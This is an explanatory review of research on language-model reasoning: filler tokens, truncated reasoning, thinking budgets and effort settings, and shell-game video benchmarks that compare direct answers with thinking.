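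Repeating the problem differs somewhat from adding filler because the extra tokens have relevant content. A transformer processes each token with access only to earlier ones, so in the first copy it processes the start of the problem before it reaches the question. In the second copy, every token can draw on the whole problem. This may be why weaker models gained more reliably from repeats than from counting.

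### Intermediate results behind the dots

Filler could improve accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the problem itself. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve a short chain of equations. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The model has to find that da is 81 before it can get 164. Filler raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on these problems from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler helped only when it came after the question.

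The researchers translated the activations at each filler token into the words or numbers they most resembled. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second later. If the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. If it answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

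They then copied the stored values at the filler tokens from one problem into another. On the equations, this changed the model's answer 35% of the time. The model gave the other problem's answer in only 6% of cases, but that answer typically rose from about 236th to 15th in its ranking of possible answers. The model therefore used information stored at the filler tokens, although they were not its only source.

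Filler and written reasoning also looked different inside the model. With written steps, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it. With filler, the values appeared in successively higher layers, in the same order as when the model answered without extra tokens, but spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task. The pattern fits the theoretical result that filler widens a computation without making it deeper.

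Extra parallel computation can still help with problems that seem to require several steps in order, as a comment on the online post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* explains. A model with too little room to work in parallel may need many layers for one step. If it can spread that step over many filler tokens, the step may take only three layers, so the model can fit more steps into the same total number of layers.

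Some of the benefit of filler, however, comes from something other than work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, digits of pi and random tokens. In one multiplication experiment with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped when the researchers prevented it from receiving any information from the earlier text, so the model could not have been using those tokens to work on the problem. They suggest that filler may sometimes help by changing how the model distributes its attention or by shifting the position of the answer.

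The same study tested 13 models using counting as filler. Opus 4.5 rose from 46% to 57% on arithmetic, close to Greenblatt's result. DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven points on multiplication but did not improve on arithmetic. Opus 4.6 rose from 62% to 92% on arithmetic, though the researchers couldn't set the start of its reply and warn that this may have biased the result. GPT-5.5 already answered 99.8% of the arithmetic problems correctly without filler.

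Filler can also lower accuracy, apparently by changing how a model responds. With lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from about 91% to almost zero, and the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. A similar change might explain Gemini 3 Pro's fall, but nobody has shown that.

### Reasoning cut short

Truncation tests measure how much of its reasoning a model needs. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,880 correct solutions to mathematics problems from four reasoning models and split each solution's reasoning into steps. They made the model answer from only the first step, then from the first two, and so on, until the answer was correct. On average, the model didn't need the last 61% to 93% of its steps, depending on the model and test set. In six of the eight combinations of model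 and test set, the first step was enough for at least half the solutions.

This result may show mainly that many of the problems were easy, rather than that most of the reasoning has no effect on the answer. The search starts with one step, so if a model could have answered a problem with no reasoning, the test still counts one step as needed and all the others as redundant. The test also stops at the first correct answer, even if a slightly longer excerpt would have led to a wrong one. And the researchers left out every problem the models had got wrong with full reasoning.

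Zhai and colleagues repeated the test by having GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that doesn't reason before it answers, answer from the truncated text. For this model, only 31% to 60% of the steps were unnecessary. In Qwen3-30B's solutions to competition problems, the share of unnecessary steps was 91% when Qwen3-30B answered and 31% when GPT-4o-mini did. The text was the same, so much of the apparent redundancy depended on the model that read it. They suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style, but it may also simply be better at finishing the calculation.

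*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after they had first reached their final answer. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing the last segment of the reasoning saved 27% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. The earlier reasoning may still be necessary even when the end is redundant.

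Cutting off the reasoning should reduce accuracy much more when the model is counting and has not yet reached the last item. Xu and colleagues' probes, described earlier, could not predict whether a digit occurred an odd or even number of times until the model had worked through the whole string in writing. Results on mathematics problems that a model can solve after one sentence of reasoning are therefore a poor guide to tasks like counting.

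### Training on the wrong maze

Training experiments most strongly challenge the idea that the content of reasoning text matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models learned to write a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. The trace records the state of the search by listing every cell the algorithm considers, with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left.

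The researchers then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with a trace from another maze, but the path at the end was still correct. The table shows accuracy on new mazes of the same kind.

| Training examples contained | Accuracy | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | Not reported |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Traces from other mazes and correct paths | 83.3% | 99.5% |

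The models in the last row never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given. In another set of experiments, the models with mismatched traces did much better on an unfamiliar type of maze, at 95% against 62%. Even models that had learned from correct traces didn't always rely on them. On mazes that required longer searches than any in training, only about half of their correct paths followed a valid trace.

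*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar result for question answering, where models that learned from incorrect intermediate steps outperformed those that learned from correct ones.

These experiments show that a trace can improve performance without recording the state in the way its words suggest. The reason for the improvement is less clear. The invalid traces might serve as filler, letting the model do more computation on the real maze in its activations. But training on traces also gives the model far more text about cells, walls and distances to learn from, which might help even if the trace did nothing when the model answered. Distinguishing these explanations would require making a model trained on mismatched traces answer without one.

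Consistency also seems to matter. Accuracy first fell as Valmeekam and colleagues mismatched more of the traces, then recovered as the mismatched share approached 100%. A model can apparently learn either to use a trace or to ignore its content, but it has trouble when the trace is only sometimes relevant.

A path through a maze is also an unusual answer because it is a list of steps, so the model can work out its current position from the moves it has already written. If the model gives only the final cup in a shell game, its answer contains no such record, so the success of irrelevant traces on mazes may not extend to that task.

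### Where the content matters

The evidence that the content of reasoning text matters is strongest when each step depends on the previous result. Changing a carry in a multiplication changes the product, and an error in the latest written arrangement misled Zhang and colleagues' models almost every time. Swapped reasoning redirected Qwen3-8B even after a lock had flipped. Extra computation can't explain these results, because the amount of text stayed roughly the same. However, the results come from small models, some of which were trained on only one kind of problem.

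Filler tokens, which give a model more computation but no reasoning content, help with short arithmetic, sums of remembered facts and brief chains of equations, at least in some large models. None of the filler experiments on large models used a long sequence of events, where theory predicts that filler should eventually fail. In the file system experiment, dots failed with only three flips, possibly because the models were small.

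The filler experiments also show that a model's score without reasoning depends on the prompt format, so a single score doesn't measure the model's underlying ability independently of that format. Opus 4.5 solves 45% of Greenblatt's competition problems directly and 51% when the prompt repeats each problem. Gemini 3 Pro scores 53% on the same arithmetic when the prompt contains only the problem, 68% when it repeats the problem and 32% when it adds counting.

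## How thinking is limited, and what each method also changes

To find out what reasoning contributes to a score, a tester would ideally change only the amount of reasoning. None of the six common methods does this perfectly, and only a hard cap enforces a chosen number of tokens.

| Method | What the tester does | Firm limit on tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | Uses a model trained to answer without long reasoning | No |
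| Empty thinking block | Starts the reply with a reasoning section that is already closed | Only inside that section |
| Hard cap | Stops the model after a set number of tokens, and may then force an answer | Yes |
| Stated budget | Tells the model how many tokens it has | Only if combined with a cap |
| Effort level | Chooses a named setting such as "low" | No |
| Adaptive thinking | Lets the model decide whether to reason, and how much | No |

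### Another model or another template

Some companies release non-reasoning and reasoning models with different weights, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so a difference in their scores also reflects the reasoning model's extra training.

Other models can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. They have learned to reason between an opening marker and a closing marker, then answer. To turn reasoning off, the software writes both markers with only line breaks between them, and the model continues from there. This changes the template, the fixed text that the software puts around the question and the reply. Templates vary, and *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a program for running DeepSeek models that writes only the closing marker.

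The empty block is a cue that the model has learned to follow, but the model can still reason after it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mid-Think* by changing the first few tokens of Qwen3-8B's replies. MATH500 and AIME are sets of math problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Start of the reply | MATH500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty block | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% |
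| Empty block, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% |
| "Okay" without any markers | 94.1% | 72.7% | 59.3% |
| Normal thinking | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% |

Adding one word after the empty thinking block more than doubled the AIME score. Yang and colleagues trace the effect to training data, in which reasoning usually begins with "Okay". In a model whose training examples began with "We need", later tokens attended most to "We" instead. A score with thinking off can therefore depend on template details that few people would think to report.

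### A cap that cuts reasoning short

The simplest method is to cap the total number of tokens a model may generate. OpenAI warns that a model can reach this limit before it writes any visible answer, and recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. A reply that hits the limit usually counts as wrong unless the tester takes some further step.

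The tester can also stop the reasoning and make the model answer from what it has written. Yang and colleagues let a model finish its reasoning, kept only the first 10% to 60% and then asked for the answer. Unlike a fixed cap, a percentage leaves more tokens for problems on which the model wrote more. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) passed the stopped reasoning of thinking models to a second call, with instructions not to solve the problem from scratch and to write "No answer" if the reasoning was insufficient. That rules out lucky guesses, which other forced-answer methods allow, so two testers could use the same cap and get different scores from the same reasoning.

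If $B$ is the budget, accuracy has two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{accuracy at } B ={}& P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct if finished}) \\ &+ P(\text{cut off}) \times P(\text{correct if cut off}).\end{aligned}$$

Take an invented test of 100 questions with four options each. With thinking off, the model gets 68 right. With unlimited thinking, it gets 84 right. Now suppose a cap of 1,000 tokens lets it finish 60 of the questions, mostly easy ones, and it gets 54 of those right. If the other 40 replies contain no answer, accuracy is

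$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0 = 54\%.$$

If the tester forces an answer and the model guesses on the 40 questions where the cap cut it off, it gets a quarter of them right, and accuracy rises to 64%. The scores with and without forced answers are both below the 68% it scored with no thinking. To beat the no-thinking score, the model would have to answer more than 35% of those 40 questions correctly.

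Reasoning that is cut short could be worse than none, because a model that starts a long solution is using a method that gives the answer only at the end, while a model with thinking off gives its best quick answer. In the five-swap shell game, for example, a correct list of positions that stops after swap 3 ends with "left". A model that has to answer at that point may repeat "left", although the ball finishes on the right.

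Accuracy on finished replies alone is also misleading in this example. It is 90% under the cap and 84% with unlimited thinking, even though the model hasn't got worse, because with unlimited thinking it also finishes the hard questions and gets some of them wrong.

### The budget curve of Skywork-R1V3

A real model shows the same dip. Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 38-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. The developers tested it on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, and defined the budget as the maximum number of tokens the model could generate.

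| Setting | Accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|
| Thinking, cap of 1,024 tokens | 61.6% |
| Thinking, cap of about 2,000 | 67.7% |
| Thinking off | 68.9% |
| Thinking, cap of about 4,000 | 72.3% |
| Thinking, cap of about 8,000 | 75.2% |
| Thinking, cap of about 16,000 | 76.0% |

The model scored 14.4 percentage points lower with the smallest cap than with the largest. If the smallest cap only cut replies short, it must have cut off at least about one reply in seven, because replies that finish in time are unaffected. The developers don't report how many replies they cut off or how many of those still contained a usable answer, so readers can't calculate the formula's separate terms.

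The model scored 61.6% at 1,024 tokens, but the same weights scored 68.9% on the same questions with thinking off. The lower score therefore understates what the model can perceive in the pictures, most likely because of unfinished replies. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a score with little thinking shows native perception.

The developers also tried banning words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which tend to introduce second thoughts. The model then wrote an average of 1,040 tokens per question and scored 74.1%. With a cap of 1,024 tokens per question, it scored 12.5 points lower, although the cap was close to that average. With the words banned, the model could still write a few long solutions, which the cap prevented.

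### Unfinished, wrong or wordy

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate completion from correctness and add the length of the output. They measure efficiency as the number of correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens:

$$E_0 = 1000 \times \frac{P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct if finished})}{\text{mean number of tokens}}.$$

They count every truncated reply as a failure, so the second half of the earlier formula disappears. Their method needs to know only whether each answer is correct, how many tokens the reply used and whether it hit the limit, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

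One of their benchmarks, CogniLoad, tests state tracking. It describes several people, lists conditional changes to them and asks about one person's final state. The prompt and output together could take up at most 32,768 tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini got 76% right with an average of 6,232 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 75% right with 14,416, so o4-mini gave about 2.3 times as many correct answers per token.

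The two parts of the numerator distinguish models further. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished, but they often reached the token limit before finishing. Many other models finished and gave a wrong answer. A higher limit would probably help the Gemini models, but there is less reason to expect it to help the others. Accuracy scores alone would not show this difference, even on a text task where perception plays no part.

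Long output can be necessary because some problems require more steps, so Kaiser and colleagues also divide the number of tokens by the amount of work in the problem. On CogniLoad, this is the number of conditions to check plus changes that affect the person in question. Models used between 13.7 and 127 tokens per unit of work. A token cap that is generous for one model can therefore be severe for another on the same sequence of events.

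### Budgets that the model knows about

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature in which the server inserts a running countdown into the conversation so that the model can pace its work, which it can't do under a cap it doesn't know about. The budget is advisory, so Claude may exceed it to complete an action. It covers tool calls and their results as well as thinking and visible text. In one of Anthropic's examples, the output of a software check uses 2,800 tokens of the budget, none of them for reasoning. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, which is too large to limit thinking on a short visual question.

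A stated budget can change what the model tries to do. Wang and colleagues gave models six problems with one shared budget, which they stated in the prompt and enforced. They also ran each problem separately to find out which ones a model could solve. When the budget was 20% of a model's usual consumption, the model most often missed a problem it could solve because it had used the budget on others. At 80%, it more often stopped after partial progress. They caution that a model may behave differently under a stricter stated limit, even if its earlier solution was short enough to fit. So a tester can't measure the effect of a stated budget by truncating replies written under a looser one.

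### Effort levels and adaptive thinking

An effort level is often a piece of text. According to Ronacher, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models get a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message), and the models have been trained to respond to it. He also describes a program for DeepSeek models that sets maximum effort with a longer passage, which tells the model to be very thorough and to test its logic against edge cases. That passage includes advice on how to solve the problem as well as how much to write.

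Anthropic's effort setting also affects actions, because it applies to every token of the response, including tool calls, and lower levels produce fewer tool calls. In long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check. If a model has a tool for zooming in on an image, lower effort might therefore make it look less closely. Part of a drop in score would then reflect poorer perception caused by gathering less information, rather than a weakness in the model's vision that thinking had been hiding.

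The same effort level can mean different amounts of work. Anthropic notes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 use different amounts of thinking at the same level, and that Opus 4.7 follows the levels more strictly than Opus 4.6. On some models, OpenAI offers a separate "pro" mode that does more work at the same effort level.

On some tasks, the effort level may make almost no difference to how much a model reasons. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, at low, medium and high effort on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and questions about relations between objects. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort. The gap was larger on some tasks with longer reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude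 that effort sets an upper limit, and that training has largely fixed how much the model writes on each problem below that limit.

The token counts clearly show that the effort setting had little control over how much the model reasoned on these tasks. The evidence that low effort puts a ceiling on reasoning tokens is more indirect. A ceiling should show up on problems that need more tokens than low effort allows, and most of these problems were short. A line in the system prompt also doesn't stop the model at any particular token, so the ceiling would have to be a learned behavior. The study covers one family of models, and o3's falling score on the theory-of-mind stories suggests that effort matters more elsewhere. Still, scores can be equal at low and high effort simply because the model reasoned about the same amount at both settings.

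With adaptive thinking, Claude also decides for each request whether to reason at all, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, so a low-effort score can mix direct and reasoned answers. Anthropic suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to the prompt to suppress thinking, so a benchmark whose standard instructions contain a similar phrase may limit thinking without the tester intending it.

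Defaults cause a similar problem. Thinking is off by default in Claude Opus 4.8 but on by default in Claude 5 and later models, so someone who reruns an old test and changes only the model name also turns thinking on.

### Reasoning in the visible answer

Turning thinking off removes the separate reasoning section, but a model can still work through the problem in its visible answer. With thinking off, Skywork-R1V3 wrote an average of 263 tokens per question, far more than it needs to name an option. Yang and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on MATH500. It wrote 2,219 tokens and scored 82.4% with an empty thinking block, and wrote 3,516 tokens and scored 90.8% with normal thinking. Both scores therefore reflect a lot of written reasoning.

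Models without a thinking mode do this too. In *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, Marie (2026) examined why a small Qwen3 "Instruct" model scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first Qwen3 version did with thinking off. The newer model wrote thousands of tokens of questions to itself, hesitations and partial attempts before it answered. Marie found that several other recent instruct models also rely on unannounced reasoning of this kind, in widely varying amounts.

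A model may even write its reasoning outside the answer. Ronacher reports that some older models, with thinking disabled, put their thoughts into a terminal command and discarded its output, so a tester who read only the final reply would have missed them.

The basic check is to count all the output tokens, including those in tool calls, and compare the total with the length of the answer. If the answer is one letter and the model wrote 200 tokens, it didn't answer directly. The count is harder to interpret when the answer is long. With an empty thinking block, Qwen3-8B averaged 760 tokens on programming problems, but many of those must have been the program.

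A tester can also restrict the answer format by asking for a single letter or number and allowing only a few tokens of output. This makes it difficult to write out any working, though on models that always think it restricts only the visible part. The format can also cause errors, as it did for the Qwen3 models that lost points on the running sum for showing their working. Testers therefore need to count replies that break the format separately, so that they don't mistake a failure to follow instructions for a failure to track the state.

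### When two budgets are comparable

Comparing two scores can show the effect of reasoning if both come from the same weights and the same template, except for the control being tested. The tools, instructions and method of extracting answers should also match. Changing the effort level always changes the prompt, so even a careful comparison of two levels measures the effect of the whole setting, including the change in prompt.

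The tester also has to report how many tokens the model actually generated, because a label such as "low" or "1,024" describes only the request. The token count shows whether the amount of reasoning changed, and in the GPT-OSS arithmetic tests it hardly changed. When there is a cap, an average is not enough, as Skywork-R1V3's results illustrate, so the report also needs to include the share of replies that hit the cap and how the tester scored them.

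No single way of setting a token budget is fair to different models in every sense. Giving each model the same number of tokens restricts those that write at length more than the others. Wang and colleagues instead set each model's budget as a percentage of the tokens it used without a limit, which cuts all models by the same proportion but lets wordier ones use more tokens. A fixed budget suits questions about cost, and a proportional one suits questions about how well a model performs when its usual reasoning is cut back.

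## The shell game on video, answered directly and with thinking

Several research groups used the shell game as a video test in 2026, and a few of their comparisons come close to the conditions just described. In March, every general-purpose model they tried scored near chance. By October, one model got every video right, although it reasoned before answering.

### Identical cups and cards

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures or video. The software samples frames from the video, and an encoder turns each frame into tokens that the model reads along with the question. If identical cups swap places between two sampled frames, the two frames look the same, so a fast shell game can be impossible however well the model tracks objects.

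Liu and Lee designed VET-Bench to avoid this problem. Each swap lasts two seconds, so a model that samples one frame per second still gets two frames, the minimum for telling which cups moved. The benchmark has 50 videos of a ball under one of three cups and 50 of a Queen of Hearts that turns face down beside two other cards, each about 12 seconds long with five swaps. The cups and the card backs are identical, and no single frame reveals a swap. An earlier benchmark, VideoReasonBench, marked each swap with an on-screen arrow. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56% there but close to chance on VET-Bench.

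Guessing gives 33% on average, but with only 50 videos, a guesser would score between about 20% and 46% in most runs, so differences within that range mean little.

Liu and Lee also checked the Perception Test, an older benchmark of real videos that includes people playing cup games. Many of its 189 cup-game clips could be solved without tracking. In some, the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, and a few clips ended after the player had lifted the cups. Removing clips with such shortcuts left 107, of which 65 showed three cups and at least one swap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full dataset, 36% on the 107 clips and 31% on the 65.

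The fall from 80% overstates what the shortcuts contributed. Gemini 3 Pro got 39 of the 107 clips right, so even if it had answered all 82 excluded clips correctly, it would have scored only 64% on the full 189. The 80% apparently covers the whole Perception Test, most of which doesn't involve cups. The 31% score is still no better than guessing.

### Misread and invented swaps

On VET-Bench, all 16 models that Liu and Lee tested scored near chance, including those that reasoned by default. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the cup games right.

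The models that did more than name an option failed in different ways. Some described the shuffling in general terms. Kimi K2.5, for example, answered that the ball was still under the middle cup because the three cups were back in their original positions at the end, but three identical cups always look as if they are. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash wrote lists in which each position followed correctly from the one before, but the swaps were often wrong.

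Liu and Lee then varied the number of swaps. With no swaps, most models were almost always right. One swap lowered their scores sharply, and a few more brought them down to chance. Tracking one swap takes only one composition, which a single forward pass can easily do, so the failure at this length suggests a problem with perception. Models also scored near chance with two cups, where they only had to work out whether the number of swaps was odd.

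The Gemini 3 models were the exception at zero swaps. They often identified the right cup at the start and then described swaps that never took place, seven of them in one example. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of the video instead of the end, the same models were nearly perfect. They had perceived the ball's position correctly, and the errors came from their written reasoning.

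In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro with what the videos showed. In one shell game, the model made a perception error when a person swapped the centre and right cups and it wrote that the left and right cups had swapped. Later in the same video, it made a composition error. It correctly wrote that the centre and right cups had swapped and that the ball had been in the centre, but it still placed the ball in the centre after the swap. Across a wider range of tracking tasks, they attributed more than half of the failures to misrecognised events and relatively few to wrong updates.

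Missing frames don't seem to be the main cause. When Yu and colleagues slowed down five-second animated videos by showing every frame five times, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose only from 51% to 54%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 39%.

### Writing the path instead of the swaps

Liu and Lee found a way to solve VET-Bench with written tokens, but the tokens had to be more precise than "left" or "middle". They used Molmo2, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained extensively to follow objects in videos. Molmo2 can write an object's coordinates every half-second when asked to track it, but when asked where the Queen of Hearts is at the end, it just replies "Left", and its answers are close to random.

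The researchers trained Molmo2 to write the coordinates first and then use them to answer. They call this Spatiotemporal Grounded Chain-of-Thought. In one of their examples, the queen starts on the right and moves to the middle in the first few seconds. The model wrote these points, on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

| Time in seconds | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 745 | 500 |
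| 1.5 | 742 | 425 |
| 2.0 | 681 | 296 |
| 2.5 | 589 | 283 |
| 3.0 | 514 | 383 |
| 3.5 | 506 | 496 |

The list continues to 12 seconds, when the queen is at 247, and the model answers "left". Each point is a state. To write the next one, the model has to find the card in the next frame that is closest to the last point, but it doesn't have to decide which two cards swapped. When the other two cards change places, the queen's coordinates stay the same. Liu and Lee think the short time steps also matter, because a description such as "between seconds 1 and 2" may cover part of one swap and part of another.

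The training used only 300 text examples with made-up coordinates and no video, and it took three minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers trained the model only on the final answer, so that it would learn to read off the last point without losing its ability to track. Accuracy rose from near chance to 91%. Most of the remaining errors came from sudden jumps in the coordinates, where the model had confused two identical objects.

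Molmo2's direct score was therefore a poor measure of its perception. The model could already follow a card across the screen, and training on text alone is unlikely to have improved its vision. But it couldn't use that ability when it had to answer in one word. Gemini 3 Pro had the opposite problem. It wrote down a position after every swap but misread the swaps.

In *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the trained Molmo2 scored 33% on the 107 real cup games from the Perception Test. Its tracking apparently worked on animated cups but not on real ones that people moved by hand.

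### Giving the tracking to another program

Yang and colleagues' system, Track, Then Bind, uses SAM 2.1 for tracking. SAM 2.1 follows outlined objects through a video but doesn't identify which of them a question is about. A vision-language model first draws boxes around the cups, and SAM 2.1 numbers the cups and follows them. The model then uses a short clip to identify which numbered cup the ball is under just after it disappears. Finally, the system produces a text description of which cup that was and how the cups are arranged at the end, and the model answers from this text without seeing the video again.

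The table gives accuracy on VET-Bench and on the 107 real cup games. Only Molmo2 had extra training for this task.

| Model | Method | Cups | Cards | Real cup games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct answer | 28% | 28% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Thinking | 28% | 24% | 37% |
| Molmo2 | Written coordinates | 92% | 90% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Track, Then Bind | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | Thinking, medium effort | 94% | 96% | 68% |
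| GPT-6.1 Sol | Thinking, medium effort | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Track, Then Bind | 100% | 100% | 71% |

Thinking, a majority vote over up to 16 direct answers and a higher frame rate all failed to help Qwen3-VL on VET-Bench. With the tracker, the same family of models solved both tasks. The tracker does both the perception and the composition, since a cup's position in the last frame is already the result of all its swaps, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two Qwen3-VL lacked.

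Accuracy depended heavily on the details of the method. With the same numbered cups on screen, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B where the ball was at the end instead of just after it disappeared. The model scored 28% on the cups and 36% on the cards. In another test, they gave the model the correct facts from the tracker in plain words but also showed it the video again. Accuracy on the cups fell from 100% to 38% because the model still relied on its own faulty reading of the video.

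The tracker was also less reliable on real videos, where it lost cups when hands crossed in front of them, for example. The system sometimes confused left and right when a question asked for the position from the player's point of view. GPT-6.1 Sol, which hardly needed a tracker, did much worse with one.

When Yang and colleagues say the two GPT models answered "directly", they mean without the tracker. Both models still reasoned, at medium effort. On the real cup games, GPT-5.5 used an average of 2,740 reasoning tokens and GPT-6.1 Sol only 125. A list of five positions fits easily into 125 tokens, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored much higher, so the amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps GPT-6.1 Sol reads the swaps better.

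The videos were public before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Sol, so the model might have memorised the answers. Yang and colleagues tested this with 56 new card videos, all of which the model answered correctly, and with mirror images of the real cup games, on which its accuracy fell by only one percentage point. These tests make memorised answers unlikely, but they don't rule out that OpenAI trained the model on similar games, which anyone can produce with Liu and Lee's published code.

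### The same model with thinking off and on

None of these results compares direct answers with thinking in the same leading model. In November, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) published this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*. They also made cup videos with 16 swaps. The last column gives the average number of tokens the model generated per VET-Bench video.

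| Model | Setting | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct answer | 30% | 26% | 32% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Thinking, high effort | 84% | 92% | 78% | 608 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct answer | 32% | 38% | 42% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Thinking, high effort | 96% | 100% | 34% | 984 |

Only the two rows for GPT-6 Sol compare results from the same model. The Claude rows come from different models, so improvements between versions may explain some of the gap. Ye and colleagues don't say why they used different Claude models, but Opus 5.5 may not have been able to answer directly. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a page of model specifications, lists thinking as "always on" for Opus 5.5 but not for Opus 5.

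Thinking raised GPT-6 Sol's score by 54 percentage points on the cups and 66 on the cards, far more than chance could explain. Without thinking, its answers averaged nine tokens, too few to list positions, so its low scores do come from direct answers. Those scores don't show that GPT-6 Sol can't see which cups move, because it couldn't have solved 84% of the cup games with thinking unless it had identified most of the swaps.

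Reasoning may have helped GPT-6 Sol read the swaps as well as combine them, and the scores don't separate the two effects. The frames probably gave it the same information in both settings, because in an ordinary transformer the activations at the video tokens don't depend on what the model writes afterwards. But with thinking on, it could examine one swap at a time and write it down before going on to the next, whereas with thinking off, it had to extract all five swaps and combine them within a few passes.

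Thinking helps in this task only if a model can identify the swaps. Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen3-VL thinking models reasoned at length and stayed near chance, while GPT-6 Sol improved greatly. The same may be true of longer games, where one misread swap usually makes the answer wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5's fall to 34% at 16 swaps is too steep for an accumulation of small errors, though. If each swap carried the same risk of error, a model that solved 96% of five-swap games would solve

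$$0.96^{16/5} \approx 88\%$$

of the 16-swap games. For GPT-6 Sol, the same calculation predicts 57%, well below the 78% it achieved. Ye and colleagues didn't investigate why the two models differed. Games with more swaps also require longer videos, so Opus 5.5 may have had trouble taking in so many frames, or it may have lost count while listing the swaps.

### A correct answer in one token

Whether a model can solve the shell game directly also depends on its training. Liu and Lee trained the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 cup videos with only the final answers. After 60 passes through the data, it was still guessing. They concluded that vision-language models can't solve the game directly even with sufficient training.

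Ye and colleagues succeeded with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model of similar size. Before training, its direct answers were right on 32% of the cup games and 40% of the card games. After training on about 20,000 games, it scored 100% on both while generating a single token. During training, the model had to give the ball's position after every quarter-second of video as well as the final answer. These extra questions were probably essential, because another version of the model, described below, never did better than guessing without them.

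GPT-6 Sol scored 30% on the same cup games when it answered directly. Qwen3.5-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, would rank far above it on direct scores, mostly because it had been trained on this game. According to the theory discussed earlier, a model can compose five swaps in a single pass, and Qwen3.5-4B learned to do this without any change to its architecture.

But the trained model scored only 37% on cup games with 16 swaps, after training on videos with at most eight. Ye and colleagues also used games based on MET-Bench, a benchmark that shows each swap as a single picture. The model had trained on picture games with up to 30 swaps, yet it scored close to chance at 30 swaps and 38% at 50.

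To find out why, the researchers trained linear probes to read the ball's position from the output of each layer. Qwen3.5-4B has eight attention layers, with layers of another type between them. After the first swaps of a picture game, the probes could read the position at an early attention layer. With about every two further swaps, the position first became readable one attention layer deeper. After about ten swaps, the probes could not read it from any layer.

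The model therefore seemed to work through the swaps in order, handling later swaps in later layers, until it ran out of layers. Composing the swaps in pairs is much more efficient, since ten swaps need only four rounds. Li, Guo and Andreas found signs of this method in small text models.

The probes also give direct evidence of what the model perceived. In picture games with 50 swaps, a probe at the fourth attention layer identified the current swap 100% of the time, but probes at that layer located the ball no better than chance. The model's low score in these games therefore reflects a failure to combine the swaps it had registered. Pictures of swaps are probably easier to read than moving cups, so this may not hold for the videos.

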